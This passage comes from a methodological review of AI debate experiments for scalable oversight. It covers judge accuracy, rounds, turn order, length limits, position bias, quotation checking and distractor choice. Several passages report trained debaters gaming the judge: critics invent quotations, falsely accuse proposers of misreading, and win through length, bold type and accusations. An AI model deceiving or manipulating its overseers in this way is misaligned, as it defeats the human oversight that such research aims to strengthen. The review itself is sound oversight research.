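Khan and colleagues found the opposite slope for consultants: the more persuasive the consultant, the less accurate the judge. Part of this is the arithmetic that limits a trusting judge's accuracy. If *w* is a consultant's win rate averaged over both sides, then

*A* ≤ 1 − |*w* − ½|

According to Arnesen and colleagues, the judge in the earlier experiment agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, so its accuracy with them could not have exceeded 60%. Khan and colleagues also added the theoretical end point, 50% accuracy at a 100% win rate, to their data when fitting the line.

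Self-play debate has no such ceiling, because the win rate is always 50%. The contrast between the two slopes therefore partly reflects how trusting the judge was. The flat trend that Arnesen and colleagues found is a fairer comparison, because their consultant's win rate rose from 36% to about 50%, which raised the ceiling on judge accuracy from 86% to about 100%.

### Other explanations for the slope

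Khan and colleagues' 20 debaters include seven versions of GPT-4-Turbo, seven of Claude 2.1, five of GPT-3.5-Turbo and one Claude 1.3, so they provide less evidence than 20 unrelated models would. The underlying model predicted persuasiveness better than anything else. Suppose the judge's accuracy were 65%, 70% and 75% for the three main models, regardless of how many drafts a debater chose from. The plot would still show a strong correlation, but it would only be comparing three models.

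GPT-4-Turbo also mostly quoted the story accurately, whereas the weaker debaters invented more quotations. Accurate quotation probably helps the correct side more, since Khan and colleagues found that judges did best when debaters could submit only quotations. This benefit of a better debater on QuALITY might not carry over to a task without a text.

When the judge can't see the text, accuracy almost inevitably rises to some extent with debater ratings. Two incompetent debaters tell the judge nothing useful, which leaves accuracy near the naive baseline, and any competent pair will improve on that. Whether accuracy keeps rising among the best debaters matters more. Arnesen and colleagues consider the relationship ambiguous for Khan and colleagues' GPT-4-level debaters, and the 2026 training runs in which critics learned to mislead the judge are another reason not to assume the trend continues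 for stronger debaters.

A flat slope can also be misleading. Errors in the ratings flatten the fitted line, especially when the debaters' true ratings are close together. If the true ratings have a standard deviation of 100 points and the errors have one of 50, the fitted slope is on average 80% of the true slope. If both standard deviations are 50, it is on average half the true slope. Kenton and colleagues' results on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge may be flat partly because the debaters' ratings differed little on those tasks.

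The choice of judge can link debater ratings to judge accuracy. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4-Turbo both picked the debaters' drafts and judged the debates. When GPT-4-Base picked the drafts instead, accuracy fell and was less strongly related to rating. However, the researchers kept the old ratings for this test. Debaters with drafts chosen by another model would probably persuade GPT-4-Turbo less often, so those ratings may be too high. Accuracy also rose with rating when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo were the judges.

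This tie to the judge is realistic for someone planning to train debaters, since training would optimise for the judge's approval in the same way. It is a problem for anyone who hopes the debaters would also help a different judge. Arnesen and colleagues found encouraging evidence that results carry over between judges. Their debaters' win rates with the trained judge correlated at 0.98 with those from an untrained GPT-4o, compared with 0.51 for consultants. There is less evidence from human judges. Khan and colleagues' two lower-rated debaters led human judges to lower accuracy than any of the GPT-4 debaters did, but the human verdicts did not reflect the rating gap between those two.

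If both axes used the same questions, luck on those questions would affect both a debater's rating and judge accuracy. A debater that happens to find a decisive quotation for a correct answer raises both, which moves its point up and to the right. A lucky find for a wrong answer raises the rating but lowers accuracy, which moves the point down and to the right. These errors cancel only if they are equally large. Khan and colleagues avoided the problem by using separate questions.

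### Rating debaters against the judge

Engels and colleagues put general ability on the horizontal axis instead of skill at beating other debaters. Because their debaters play against the judge, the rating formula, with *J* for the judge's rating and *D* for the debaters', becomes

*A* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*D* − *J*)/400))

*D* measures how often a pair of debaters leaves the judge with the wrong answer, so for any given judge, a higher *D* means lower accuracy by definition. Plotting accuracy against *D* would therefore be circular, and the slope would be downward. Engels and colleagues instead plotted both ratings against scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers.

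As on TruthfulQA, judge ratings rose and debater ratings stayed flat on two other datasets, one of them QuALITY. On a fourth, a set of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ, both ratings were mostly flat. A flat *D* means the judge was about equally accurate whether the debaters were weak or strong. Khan and colleagues' result would appear as a falling *D*, so the two studies disagree more than their descriptions suggest.

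Engels and colleagues expected a flat line because debate is adversarial. But the format only ensures that both sides improve together, so the correct side could still improve faster. With only 20 questions per dataset, they could easily have missed a modest fall in *D*.

They then used the fitted lines to estimate how well a weaker system could supervise a stronger one, if necessary through a chain of models in which each oversees the next. When the stronger system was rated 400 points higher in general ability, they estimated a 51.7% chance of success for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for three other oversight games, one of which involved finding hidden flaws in code. Debate's lead is mostly due to the judge having only two answers to choose from, since random guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

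## Rounds, turn order and who ends the debate

In a one-round debate, each side makes its case without having read the other's, so the judge hears no rebuttals. In a second round, each debater can attack the other's argument, and in a third, each can answer the attacks on its own. Khan and colleagues chose three rounds because they considered it the smallest number that allows a reasonable exchange.

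If a lie is easier to refute than to tell, a judge who reads only the opening statements should do much worse than one who also reads the replies. Most experiments that vary the number of rounds have found no such effect, at least with debaters not trained to debate.

### Two early null results

In the one-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues, judges had 90 seconds with the story on every question. On some questions they saw only the story, on others they also saw excerpts picked by the two writers, and on the rest they saw the story, the excerpts and the writers' arguments. Judges did worst with the story alone and best with the excerpts but no arguments. Parrish and colleagues thought the arguments might have misled some judges because the writers had worked independently, so neither pointed out the weaknesses in the other's argument.

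In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested a second turn of debate by hiring writers to attack the existing arguments. Judges answered once after the opening arguments and again after the counter-arguments, with up to five minutes each time. In a control condition, they saw the excerpts without any arguments. Judges could abstain, and the original scoring encouraged them to when they were less than 60% sure. The researchers later raised this threshold to 75%.

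| | With arguments: before → after counter-arguments | Excerpts only: first → second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 60% threshold | 72.8% → 72.2% | 74.8% → 74.8% |
| Wrong, 60% threshold | 20.4% → 20.7% | 17.1% → 17.5% |
| Correct, 75% threshold | 60.6% → 64.7% | 63.3% → 66.7% |
| Wrong, 75% threshold | 13.3% → 13.3% | 13.7% → 13.7% |

The counter-arguments made almost no difference. With the higher threshold, the share of correct answers rose by four points after judges read them, but it also rose by three points in the control condition. In both conditions, judges abstained less on their second answer. Poor writing is an unlikely explanation, since two people rated a sample of the arguments at an average of more than 7 out of 10. However, the main experiment had at most 16 judges, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

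Later experiments with positive results differed in several ways besides the number of rounds. Michael and colleagues hid the story from their judges, whereas Parrish and colleagues' judges could look for the answer themselves. Michael and colleagues' judges could also ask questions, and the debaters had to keep defending what they had written until the judge was satisfied. In the two-turn experiment, writers never had to defend their texts to the judge.

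The studies also used different baselines. Parrish and colleagues' control condition already included the excerpts each side had picked as evidence, so their experiment tested what the arguments added. Khan and colleagues' naive baseline had no excerpts, so their 28-point gain included the value of the quotations. The early null results are therefore compatible with the later gains, and we can't credit the gains to the extra rounds.

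### Adding and removing rounds with prompted debaters

Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds on 400 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as both debaters. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. As a judge, GPT-4-Turbo stayed accurate in longer debates, but weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round. Each round also makes the transcript longer, so the weaker judges may have struggled with the amount of text rather than the content of the replies.

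Consultancy improved with more rounds. Both honest and dishonest consultants became less persuasive, and Khan and colleagues suspect that asking more questions made the judge less inclined to believe whatever the consultant said. With these models, debate's lead over consultancy would therefore have looked larger in a one-round experiment and smaller in a six-round one.

Khan and colleagues infer from the lack of improvement in debate that the incorrect side becomes more persuasive as the rounds continue. But the model that picked the debaters' drafts gave the incorrect side's arguments a smaller chance of winning in each successive round, and the correct side's a larger one. That model was GPT-4-Turbo, their strongest judge, so perhaps the incorrect side became more persuasive only to the weaker judges.

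Kenton and colleagues (2024) compared one round with three in both debate and consultancy, across a wider range of tasks, and found no significant effect on accuracy. They called this a mildly negative sign for debate.

The most precise result comes from Elasky and colleagues, who removed the rebuttals from their proposer–critic debates. For the three pairs of models in which debate helped, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. The rebuttals could therefore have changed accuracy by at most six points for the pair with the lowest agreement and one point for the pair with the highest. For the other two pairs, debate gave no benefit with or without rebuttals. The rebuttals may have made the judges in those two pairs more careful, though their scores did not improve. The share of correct verdicts that involved real checking rose from 16% without rebuttals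 to 31% with them for the gpt-oss judge, and from 25% to 53% for the small Qwen judge.

However, even the shortest version of this experiment includes a criticism, because the critic reads the proposer's solution before writing its opening. In a debate between two assigned sides, the openings contain no criticism of the opponent's argument. Elasky and colleagues' result therefore suggests that one good critique is enough for a judge at test time, while the results of Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues suggest that model judges can often do without one.

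One reason may be that prompted debaters make poor use of later rounds. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, 35% of the text that GPT-4 debaters quoted had already appeared in the debate, compared with 3% for human debaters. Judges rated GPT-4's engagement with its opponent at 1.6 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for people. Khan and colleagues found similar problems in the debates that human judges got wrong. In 26% of these, the correct side had not responded adequately to its opponent, and debaters often repeated old quotations when they needed new evidence. These were 2023 models, and Elasky and colleagues' null result with much stronger ones suggests that weak debaters are only part of the explanation.

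Human judges may also need more rounds than models do. Of the 16 human judges who answered Khan and colleagues' survey, none reported usually deciding after the first round, and 44% thought that more than three rounds would be useful. But the six-round test used only model judges, so we don't know whether extra rounds would have made the human judges more accurate.

### Why trained debaters may be different

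Removing the rebuttals from a debate doesn't change a prompted model's opening statement, because the model hasn't been trained, by losing debates, to avoid false claims that an opponent could expose. Comparing debates with and without rebuttals therefore measures only what the judge learns from reading them.

Rebuttals could also work as a deterrent. A model trained in debates where opponents can reply may learn to make claims that survive a reply. Its opening statements would then be more reliable, even if the judge learned little from the rebuttals. Michael and colleagues make this argument for debates without a fixed length, where the opponent might always get another turn. To test it, researchers would have to train models with and without rebuttals and compare the results.

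Arnesen and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since training debaters against an opponent made judges more accurate even though the rebuttals seemed to have little effect.

Arcadia Alignment, a group working on scalable oversight, tried a cheaper substitute for training in 2026. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in the longest version, 20 rebuttals to each critique. That makes about 52,500 texts per question. A weaker model scored each exchange by how likely the proposer was to win. The researchers then imitated pressure to win by drawing *n* solutions at random and keeping the one with the highest score. If the *N* solutions are ranked from 1 (worst) to *N* (best), the chance of keeping the solution with rank *r* is

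(*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ

With 50 solutions, the top-ranked one has a 2% chance of being selected when *n* is 1 and an 18% chance when *n* is 10. The researchers increased *n* and measured how often the selected solution was correct. They could select critiques and rebuttals the same way.

On ten programming problems, selecting solutions for the judge's approval without a critique raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Accuracy rose when the judge read a critique, and rose further with a rebuttal. A rebuttal also helped on ARC-AGI-1, an easier predecessor of the puzzles that Elasky and colleagues used. On formal mathematical proofs, the critique helped, but the rebuttal raised the proposer's win rate and lowered its accuracy.

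The extra rounds also use more computation, so Arcadia Alignment ran a control that let the proposer's thinking run as long as the longest debate transcript. Debate still did better on the programming problems and puzzles, but extra thinking did better on the proofs. Selecting the most damaging critiques made no clear difference, so most of the benefit came from having a critique at all.

These results show that a round can matter more when answers are selected for the judge's approval than when the judge only labels a fixed set of answers. They are preliminary because the main experiment covered only 28 questions. The judge also had to answer without reasoning first, and the debaters could not reason privately. Critics sometimes announced several flaws and then withdrew them before finding a real one, which probably made the judge distrust that one too.

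Kenton and colleagues (2026) tested an extra round during training. In their shorter debate, the proposer gave a solution and the critic attacked it, while the longer version also let the proposer reply. In preliminary experiments with their standard judge, the reply gave no advantage, since the judge's performance already held up well. With a weakened judge that could not reason before answering, the reply slowed the decline in the quality of its verdicts and led to more accurate solutions. These solutions were nearly as accurate as those produced with the standard judge and no reply.

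In the shorter debates with the weakened judge, the critic learned to invent quotations and to claim falsely that the proposer had misread the problem. In the longer debates, the proposer learned to respond with bold type, capital letters and accusations. The judge paid more attention to the mathematics, but Kenton and colleagues had hoped for better arguments from both sides.

An extra round can also do harm during training, as it did when Wells and colleagues gave the critic a second speech that the proposer couldn't answer. In Kenton and colleagues' longer debates, the proposer gave the extra speech. The two experiments differed in many other ways, but the contrast suggests that who speaks last may matter as much as the number of rounds.

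### Simultaneous and sequential turns

With simultaneous turns, both debaters write at once and see only the earlier rounds. With sequential turns, one debater writes and the other reads that speech before replying. In a sequential debate of *n* rounds, the second speaker can respond to all *n* of the opponent's speeches, but the first speaker can respond to only *n* − 1 because the debate ends after the second speaker's last speech. In a simultaneous debate, each side can respond to *n* − 1 speeches, so neither has this advantage.

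Michael and colleagues used simultaneous openings followed by sequential turns. They also held back each round's speeches until both were ready, because the incorrect side often took longer to write and the judge could have used the delay as a clue.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) compared simultaneous and sequential debates and found no significant difference in judge accuracy. They concluded that the last speaker's potential advantage was unimportant. But accuracy is a poor test of that advantage when the correct side speaks first in half the debates. Suppose the judge is right 70% of the time with simultaneous turns, and that with sequential turns the judge is right 80% of the time when the correct side speaks second and 60% when it speaks first. Average accuracy is still 70%, but the second speaker wins 60% of all debates. Experimenters have to report the second speaker's win rate to detect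 this.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) reported the effect of speaking order in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. They ran 290 sequential debates for each of six pairs of models. If order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145, with a standard deviation of 8.5. The second speaker won far more often than that in every pair except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The experiment's design could also explain this result. The first speaker chose its position after reading about an imaginary judge who disagreed with it, so it often argued against its own beliefs. If the real judge shared the models' usual moral views, the first speaker often left the second speaker with the position the judge already preferred. The second speaker would then win more often even if speaking order had no effect.

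Carro and colleagues alternated which model spoke first, but the first speaker always chose which position to defend. They couldn't swap the speeches in the transcript afterwards, as researchers do with simultaneous debates, because the replies would no longer make sense. A cleaner test would fix which model defends which position and run every debate twice, once with each side opening.

In a proposer–critic debate, turn order can also change the kind of mistake the judge makes. Any advantage from speaking last leads to more rejections if the critic has it and more approvals if the proposer does. The formal proof results in Arcadia Alignment's experiment fit this pattern, since adding a rebuttal raised the proposer's win rate and lowered its accuracy. Elasky and colleagues avoided the problem in the speeches after the solution by having both sides write at the same time.

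### Debates that the judge ends

Michael and colleagues let their judges decide when to stop, with a small penalty for each round, and human debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average. The judges sometimes stopped too soon. They reached a wrong verdict in 24 of the 154 human debates, a count calculated from the reported percentages. In six of the 24, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could refute the other. In another two, the judge changed sides and ended the debate at once, so neither debater could respond to the judge's new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round in both situations, or rewarding correct verdicts more.

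Six of the 24 errors occurred in one-round debates, but we can't tell whether these debates were especially unreliable without knowing how many there were. If 38 of the 154 debates ended after one round, their error rate was about 16%, the same as the overall rate.

Even if we knew the accuracy for each debate length, we couldn't use it to measure the effect of adding rounds, because judges decide when to stop based on what they believe. Suppose half the questions are easy, and the judge stops after one round with 95% accuracy. On the hard half, the judge would be 60% accurate after one round but continues to a third and reaches 70%. Longer debates then look less accurate, although the extra rounds raised accuracy on the hard questions by ten percentage points. The comparison can also overstate the benefit of extra rounds if judges give up early on questions they find hopeless.

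The number of rounds is still a useful outcome to measure. Human debates were 68% as long as human consultancies and used 61% as much quoted evidence, but judges were more accurate after the debates. This is good evidence that debate was the more efficient format for these judges, though it doesn't establish how many rounds an experiment should use.

Fixed-length debates allow a direct comparison between lengths, but the debaters know which speech will be last and therefore can't be answered. An experimenter could avoid this problem by choosing the number of rounds at random and not telling the debaters.

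### Questions from the judge

Letting judges ask about whatever they are unsure of has not clearly improved their accuracy in experiments. In the Pashkov debate, the judge's request for a longer quotation did lead the incorrect side to reveal the lines about the invoice. But Khan and colleagues were surprised to find that human judges were equally accurate whether they could comment between rounds or only read the finished transcript. With model judges, accuracy was slightly lower in debates where GPT-4-Turbo had asked questions. Elasky and colleagues also found no significant effect in a pilot with their larger Qwen model, and left questions out of their main experiment.

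In a debate, the opponent knows the story and may already be asking the questions that matter. A consultant has no opponent, so only the judge's questions challenge it. Removing those questions could therefore weaken consultancy more than debate and make debate look better by comparison. Khan and colleagues' experiment doesn't show whether this happens, because GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant even in the sessions where the human judge only read the transcript.

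## Length limits and answer position

Each extra round makes the transcript longer, and model judges tend to favour the debater who writes more. They also tend to favour an answer because of its position, such as being listed first. An experimenter who doesn't control for these biases can mistake their effects for an effect of debate.

### Longer arguments get higher ratings

Khan and colleagues tested whether debaters improve when another model criticises their drafts. The revised arguments won more often, but they were also much longer, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the criticism had improved them. They then ran a tournament between six debaters on 291 questions, in which Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo were each asked for arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, debaters' ratings rose with the length of their arguments.

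They call this a bias towards long arguments over shorter, more truthful ones. The tournament doesn't quite establish that, because the judge couldn't see the story and a 300-word argument has room for more evidence than a 100-word one. Padding arguments with filler would test for the bias more directly. The explanation hardly matters when comparing debaters, though, because length raises the rating either way.

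In self-play, neither side writes more on average, so a judge's preference for length mostly adds noise. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time when it weighs the evidence, but in one debate out of five it picks whichever side wrote more. If the side that wrote more is correct half the time, accuracy falls from 80% to 74%, and the experiment understates how well debate works.

Asking a model for a certain length is not enough to control how long its arguments are. Claude sometimes wrote 70 words more than the prompt asked for, while GPT-4-Turbo kept closer to the target. Khan and colleagues therefore asked debaters for 100 words and rejected any argument shorter than 70 or longer than 150. They generated three times as many candidates as they needed, so a debater that chose the best of 16 had 48 candidates per turn. If too few were within the range, they added rejected ones to reach the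 required number, cutting any that were too long and marking the cut with a visible note.

This range still lets one debater write twice as much as another. In the main tournament, debaters that revised their arguments after criticism tended to write more than the others. But they were less persuasive than debaters that chose the best of many drafts, so length can't explain that result.

A length limit can also keep out evidence the judge needs. Khan and colleagues describe a debate about why a character called Paul is in Tangier. In the story, two visitors to Earth tell each other why they have come. One is looking for meat and the other is scouting for thrill-seeking tourists, and the debaters disagreed about which one was Paul. The passage that settles it is about 90 words long, nearly the target length of a whole argument. The correct side could have won by quoting the right part of the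 passage, but it quoted a different part, repeated it in later rounds and lost.

### Equal text for debate and consultancy

A debate has two speakers and a consultancy has one, so if every speaker has the same limit, the judge gets twice as much text in a debate. Any advantage for debate might then come from the extra text. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's allowance for this reason, to 1,500 characters per turn. Khan and colleagues allowed debaters 150 words per argument and consultants 300, so three rounds came to at most 900 words in either condition. They introduced this rule partway through their human experiments to check whether debate had been winning because its transcripts were longer, and found that debate still beat consultancy.

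Speakers with equal length limits may still write different amounts. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the two human debaters together wrote 1,319 characters per round, compared with 1,004 for a human consultant. But consultancies lasted 4.0 rounds on average and debates 2.7. Multiplying characters per round by the number of rounds gives roughly 3,600 characters per debate and 4,000 per consultancy. Debates were therefore about 89% as long in characters, and the reported figure of 68% seems to be based on rounds. Judges were more accurate in debates despite reading slightly less, so the amount of text can't explain debate's advantage in that experiment.

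Kenton and colleagues (2024) gave debaters and consultants the same limit of 150 words per turn. Over three rounds, their judges could read 900 words of argument in a debate but only 450 in a consultancy. This favours debate, especially on tasks with a hidden text, where longer arguments can include more of the source. The extra length probably doesn't explain their whole result, because cutting debates to a single round, or 300 words, had no significant effect on accuracy.

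Doubling the consultant's word limit could also make debate look better by comparison. A consultant with the wrong answer gets 300 words per round, while the incorrect side of a debate gets 150. If the judge finds longer arguments more convincing, the larger limit helps both honest and dishonest consultants, but a trusting judge already believes nearly all the honest ones. The main effect may therefore be that the judge believes more of the dishonest ones, which would lower consultancy accuracy. The double consultancy that Arnesen and colleagues used avoids this problem because the judge reads two separate consultants, and each can have the same limit as one side of a debate.

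### Training a critic without a limit

A prompted debater may happen to write long arguments, but training can teach a debater to write them because they win. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues (2026), critiques had no word limit and grew much longer during training. The critic soon won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was correct.

They restored the balance by limiting critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words, with no limit on the solution itself. The prompt stated the limit, and the model lost some reward for every word above it. This kind of penalty works only if extra words cost more than they gain. Each of the judge's eight votes was worth 0.125 to the critic. If every excess word cost 0.001, a critic could profitably write 100 extra words to win one more vote. At 0.002 per word it could not. (These prices are illustrative.)

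Training went similarly under all three limits, and peak accuracy was about the same. But at 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the game. Kenton and colleagues did not test any limits between 150 words and no limit, so the length at which the game becomes unbalanced is unknown, and it probably also depends on the judge.

They acknowledge that a critic limited to 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error clearly or with enough nuance, even when a longer explanation would help the judge. They also think that, with current models and protocols, debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. Their positive result therefore supports debate with short critiques, but it provides little evidence about debates without a length limit.

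### Judges who favour a position

A judge has a position bias if its verdict depends on which answer comes first. Khan and colleagues measured this by showing judges the same arguments with answers A and B swapped. On 47 questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo had the largest bias under every protocol. GPT-4-Turbo and human judges had much smaller biases, although the human bias was larger when people answered without a transcript, perhaps because judges fall back on position when they are guessing.

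The bias matters most if the correct answer always appears in the same place. Suppose a judge picks the first answer in a share *b* of cases, regardless of the arguments, and is right in a share *a* of the rest. Its accuracy is

*b* + (1 − *b*)*a* if the correct answer always comes first

(1 − *b*)*a* if it always comes second

*b*/2 + (1 − *b*)*a* if it comes first half the time

The table applies these formulas to a judge who leans towards the first answer more strongly after a debate than when answering alone.

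| | After a debate | Answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the first answer regardless (*b*) | 20% | 5% |
| Right in the remaining cases (*a*) | 75% | 70% |
| Accuracy, correct answer always first | 80% | 71.5% |
| Accuracy, correct answer always second | 60% | 66.5% |
| Accuracy, correct answer first half the time | 70% | 69% |

Debate helps this judge by one point when the correct answer appears first and second equally often. It seems to help by 8.5 points when the correct answer is always first, and to do harm when the correct answer is always second.

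Kenton and colleagues (2024) recorded the average position of the answers their judges chose. A judge with no preference between the first and second answer would average 1.5. Judges often deviated from this, more so in debate than under other protocols.

Kenton and colleagues report in a footnote, citing private communication, that the correct answer came first whenever Khan and colleagues judged debates in only one order. This probably doesn't affect Khan and colleagues' headline results, because their model judges saw every debate in both orders and their human judges saw the answers in random order. But a researcher who reused the single-order setup to save money would inflate the measured accuracy of any judge that favours the first answer.

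### Swapping, rerunning and randomising

Researchers have three ways to stop position from favouring the correct answer.

| Method | Debates per question | Verdicts per question | What changes between the two orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap one transcript | 1 | 2 | Position only |
| Run a new debate in the other order | 2 | 2 | Position and arguments |
| Randomise the order | 1 | 1 | Each question has only one order |

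Khan and colleagues swapped the debaters' positions in transcripts. This isolates the effect of position best because the judge reads the same arguments both times. The arguments must still make sense after the swap, so the debaters' prompts never mentioned A, B or the opponent's name, and each debater saw a version of the transcript with its own arguments first. Human judges in interactive debates tend to address debaters by name or letter, so the researchers had to run those debates separately for each position.

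Even a clean swap of the answers changes each answer's letter, its place in the list, and whether its defender's speech comes first in each round, all at once. The swap can show that a judge has a position bias, but not which of these changes causes it.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) generated a new debate for the reverse order. If the verdict changes, the cause could be the position or the new arguments, so this is a poor way to measure bias on a single question. However, it averages over more of the variation in what debaters write. Using both orders instead of a single random one did not significantly change mean accuracy and slightly reduced the variance. They conclude that randomising the order is enough.

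Randomizing the answer order is adequate for estimating average accuracy. With 128 questions per task, the share of questions in which the correct answer comes first will typically differ from half by about 4.4 percentage points. For the judge in the example, whose accuracy differs by 20 points between the two layouts, that shifts the result by about 0.9 points, compared with an ordinary sampling error of about four points on 128 verdicts. An experimenter can remove even this small shift by placing the correct answer first in exactly half of the questions.

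Neither randomising nor averaging makes the judge less biased. The judge in the example is still right 70% of the time, instead of the 75% it would reach by always weighing the arguments. Judging both orders identifies the doubtful cases, since a verdict that changes with the order can't be trusted. If a supervisor set those cases aside, this judge would be right on 75% of the rest. The judge's confidence can't replace the second reading, since Khan and colleagues found GPT-4-Turbo highly confident in some verdicts that it reversed when the order changed.

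### Checking quotations

When the judge can't see the text, debaters can also win by inventing evidence. Khan and colleagues used a tool that checks quotations by looking for an exact match in the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. A quotation fails the check if even one word is wrong or if the debater didn't mark it as a quotation.

Verifying quotations is useless if it doesn't affect the judge's decisions. Khan and colleagues tested this by taking finished debates on 150 questions and relabelling one side's verified quotations as unverified. With their first prompts, accuracy hardly changed, whichever side they relabelled, which showed that the judge gave unverified quotations as much weight as verified ones. After they rewrote the prompt with more explicit instructions, accuracy was high when the incorrect side's quotations were labelled unverified and low when the correct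 side's were. The test is easy to run, and any experiment with a similar tool could include it.

Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations contributed by comparing three versions of debate and consultancy, with GPT-4-Turbo as both expert and judge. In both formats, accuracy was lowest when experts could write arguments but not use the quotation tool, higher with arguments and quotations together, and highest with quotations alone. The researchers suggest that free prose helps the incorrect side, which can use it to lie or to describe the story misleadingly. They kept the arguments because the combination is more natural for people to read.

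Kenton and colleagues (2024) see a weakness in the task, since verified quotations seem to contribute more to the judge's accuracy than argument does. A supervisor of very capable systems may have no similar tool for verifying evidence, so accuracy in these experiments may overstate what debate could achieve without one. Limits on quotation matter for the same reason. Michael and colleagues allowed quotations to fill at most a third of a debater's text. Khan and colleagues set no separate limit, so their debaters could have used all 900 words for quotations, which is about a sixth of a typical story.

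The tool checks wording, but a genuine quotation can still mislead. In one debate that Khan and colleagues published, the question was what a girl called Teena does in the first two chapters of a story. The incorrect side claimed that her friend Eddie taught her about isotopes on a hike, and quoted his explanation at length. The correct side replied that Eddie gave the explanation at dinner, after the hike, and quoted Teena's mother asking him for it. The judge accepted this and gave the correct answer a probability of 85%.

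## Choosing the questions and the wrong answers

The question about Teena suits a debate because the story settles it, a judge who hasn't read the story can't know the answer, and the debater arguing for the wrong answer has a real passage to quote. Every question needs all three properties. If the answer labelled correct is actually wrong, the experiment marks a judge wrong for choosing the right one. If the judge already knows the answer, the debate can't help. If there is nothing to say for the wrong answer, the experiment doesn't test whether the judge can resist a good argument for a wrong answer.

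These requirements conflict. For hard questions, the answers labeled correct are often doubtful, and the most tempting wrong answers are sometimes partly right.

### Five filters on QuALITY

The people who wrote QuALITY's questions read a whole story first and gave each question four possible answers. Other readers then answered the questions with either unlimited time or only 45 seconds to look at the text. They also rated how clear each question was and how much of the story was needed to answer it.

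Khan and colleagues wanted questions hard enough for a real debate but with clear answers. They used only science fiction, mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, which their judges had probably never read. They then applied five filters:

| Condition for keeping a question | Problem it guards against |
|---|---|
| Every untimed reader chose the labelled answer | The label is wrong |
| Fewer than half of the hurried readers chose it | The question is too easy |
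| Every untimed reader called the question answerable and unambiguous | No answer is clearly right |
| Untimed readers gave an average rating of at least 1.5 for the context needed | A single quotation settles the question |
| The writer's answer matches the one the readers voted for | Writer and readers understood the question differently |

Unanimity is weaker evidence that a label is correct when there are fewer readers. Michael and colleagues, who filtered QuALITY in a similar way, report that three untimed readers checked each training question and five checked each development question. If a question is slightly ambiguous and each careful reader has an 80% chance of choosing the labelled answer, it would pass with three readers 51% of the time and with five readers 33% of the time. Khan and colleagues took their 400 self-play questions from the training set and their 291 tournament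 questions from the development set, so the self-play questions probably include more doubtful labels.

The difficulty filter is also noisy. If 60% of hurried readers would answer a question correctly, there is still a 32% chance that at most two out of five will.

Requiring more context makes answers harder to prove with short quotations, because the evidence is spread across several passages. Khan and colleagues reviewed the debates that human judges got wrong and found that the correct answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotations in 26% of them and required large inferences or guesses beyond the text in 14%.

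The filters left plenty of questions for model judges, but human judges could see each story only once. For the human experiments, Khan and colleagues also checked every question by hand and removed those with answers such as "all of the above", which make no sense with only two options. This left 200 questions. Seven trial experiments used 144 of them, and the final test used 47.

Later studies don't always filter as strictly. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* used QuALITY's own "hard" flag, took at most one question per article, and chose the shortest articles first. Short articles take less compute to process, but the debaters can quote a larger share of them, which narrows the gap between what the debaters and the judge know.

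### The best distractor or a random one

Each QuALITY question has three wrong answers, but a debate needs only one. Michael et al. and Khan et al. both chose the one that most untimed readers had labelled the best distractor. Khan et al. found that this made concessions less common, because a long story usually contains passages that seem to support a plausible wrong answer.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) generally paired the correct answer with a wrong one drawn at random, in sets such as MMLU (school and college exam questions) and GPQA (very difficult science questions). For QuALITY, they reused Khan and colleagues' 400 questions, along with the wrong answers already chosen for them.

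Suppose a question has three wrong answers, one plausible and two absurd. When choosing between the correct answer and the plausible one, a judge is right 50% of the time alone, 76% after a debate and 92% with the debaters' information. When the wrong answer is absurd, the judge is right 98% of the time in all three conditions. If the wrong answer is chosen at random, it will be an absurd one two times out of three.

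| | Plausible distractor | Random distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 50% | 82% |
| After a debate | 76% | 91% |
| With the debaters' information | 92% | 96% |
| Gain from debate | 26 points | 9 points |

Drawing the distractors at random raises accuracy in every condition and cuts the measured gain from debate by about two thirds. Debate appears to work better with random distractors if judged only by the 91% accuracy, but worse if judged only by the gain. The performance gap recovered is 62% in both columns, but a small error in any of the accuracies changes it three times as much with random distractors.

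Absurd wrong answers can also bias the comparison in debate's favour, because debaters concede more often when defending them. Khan and colleagues found that on question sets such as MMLU, models struggled to argue convincingly for a wrong answer and often gave up or admitted the errors they had introduced. Kenton and colleagues did not vary the choice of wrong answer, so we can't tell how much it contributed to their mixed results on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge.

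When a dataset has no list of wrong answers, the experimenters have to make them. For PrOntoQA, which consists of artificial logic problems, Kenton and colleagues took a correct chain of reasoning and replaced "is" with "is not" and vice versa. For GSM8K, which consists of grade-school maths problems, they had Gemini 1.0 Pro write 32 programs per problem, then chose one that gave the right answer and one that gave a wrong answer. A model's real mistake is closer to what a supervisor would face than a reversed sentence, but sampling programs this way works only on problems that the model sometimes gets wrong. If the model solves a problem 95% of the time, 32 attempts will include at least one mistake in 81% of cases. At 99%, that falls to 28%, so using a stronger model would leave a smaller and different set of problems to debate.

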